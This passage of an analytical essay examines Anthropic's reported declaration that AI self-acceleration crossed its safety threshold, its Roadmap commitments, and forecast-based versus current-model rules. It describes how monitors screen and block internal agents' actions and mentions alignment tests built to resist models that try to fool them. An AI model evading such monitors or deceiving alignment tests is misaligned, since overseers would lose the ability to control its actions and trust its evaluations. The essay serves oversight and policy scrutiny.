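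The worry about giving rivals a recipe is fair, since a safety review should not speed up the race. But that worry justifies withholding the evidence only from other developers. A second evaluator or a government body could read the full report in confidence. Mowshowitz, for example, wants Congress to see it, by subpoena if necessary.

According to Rodriguez, Anthropic stated in a filing for its share offering that it had crossed the threshold, based on both its current pace and what it expected from its next models. It was still evaluating the implications. Companies have strong legal reasons to be accurate in a prospectus, but saying the threshold has been crossed could also attract investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the company's earlier filing to mean that its business plan centers on AI that improves AI, and that Anthropic argues it will lose to its rivals without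 it.

Crossing the threshold didn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything. As Williams and Freund explain, it commits the company to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Version 3.4 lists these measures:

- ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers
- complete logs of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for security threats and worrying behaviour
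- systematic tests of the models' alignment, including attempts to fool the tests
- an internal team that finds ways around Anthropic's safeguards better than all the participants in its public bug bounty combined
- Risk Reports on the state of this work, with at least one independent outside reviewer

Rodriguez wants Anthropic to deliver security that would stop the best-resourced hackers. In its policy, Anthropic commits only to completing research projects on such security. It recommends the security itself, roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels, for the whole industry. A reader could easily mistake the recommendation for a promise, and the difference is large enough that Anthropic should state it plainly whenever it announces that a model has crossed a threshold.

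Monitoring was further along. In August about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and an automatic monitor checked each action before the agent could carry it out. Business Today reports that the monitor blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' records afterwards and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. So Anthropic had built part of what the threshold calls for before it declared the threshold crossed. The figures don't show how many harmful actions the monitors missed.

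On November 9, four days after METR's reports, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model that it promoted for cost and speed, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Only vetted organisations could use the Mythos version. The larger changes came on November 30, with the delay to pre-training and the 14-day wait before new models work on their successors. Amodei presented both as part of pacing the frontier.

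### What each view would have required

| Date in 2026 | Current-model verdict | Forecast-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| July, as Model 2 finishes training | Test Model 2 and let staff use it if the risk is low | Also start the threshold's safeguards, and decide what must be ready before Model 3 |
| August, with the Risk Report | Report a low risk and a speed-up of roughly 2 | Also declare that a doubling is expected, with a probability and a date |
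| November, after METR's reports | Judge Fable 5.2 on its own tests and safeguards | Also hold the next training run until its safeguards are likely to be ready in time |

In July the two views would have differed mainly over preparation. Under either, staff could have used Model 2, since nobody has shown that it was too dangerous for that. But Model 2 was helping to build Model 3, and Anthropic had an indicator close to 2. Under a forecast-based rule, Anthropic would have started early security work without waiting to learn whether the indicator was above or below 2.

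By August, Anthropic needed a better description of the evidence than "not yet", even for a strict verdict on its current model. Under a forecast-based rule, it would have gone further and announced the crossing about three months earlier than it did. At twice its old rate, the company makes as much progress in three months as it used to make in six. It is hard to say how much sooner the safeguards would have been ready, because Anthropic was already working towards its Roadmap goals. An August announcement would at least have let outsiders ask whether a security upgrade planned for July 2027 was soon enough. It would also have covered Models 3 and 4, which finished training after the August report's cutoff and might otherwise not have appeared in a Risk Report until February 2027.

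In November neither view gave a clear reason to block Fable 5.2, since the acceleration came from internal models. The views differed on the next training run, which a current-model verdict could not cover until there was something to test. A forecast-based rule would have required Anthropic, before training began, to estimate what the run would produce and show that its security and monitoring would be adequate for it. Anthropic's conditional delay until January comes close to this in practice, though Amodei did not say how much safety and security would have to improve.
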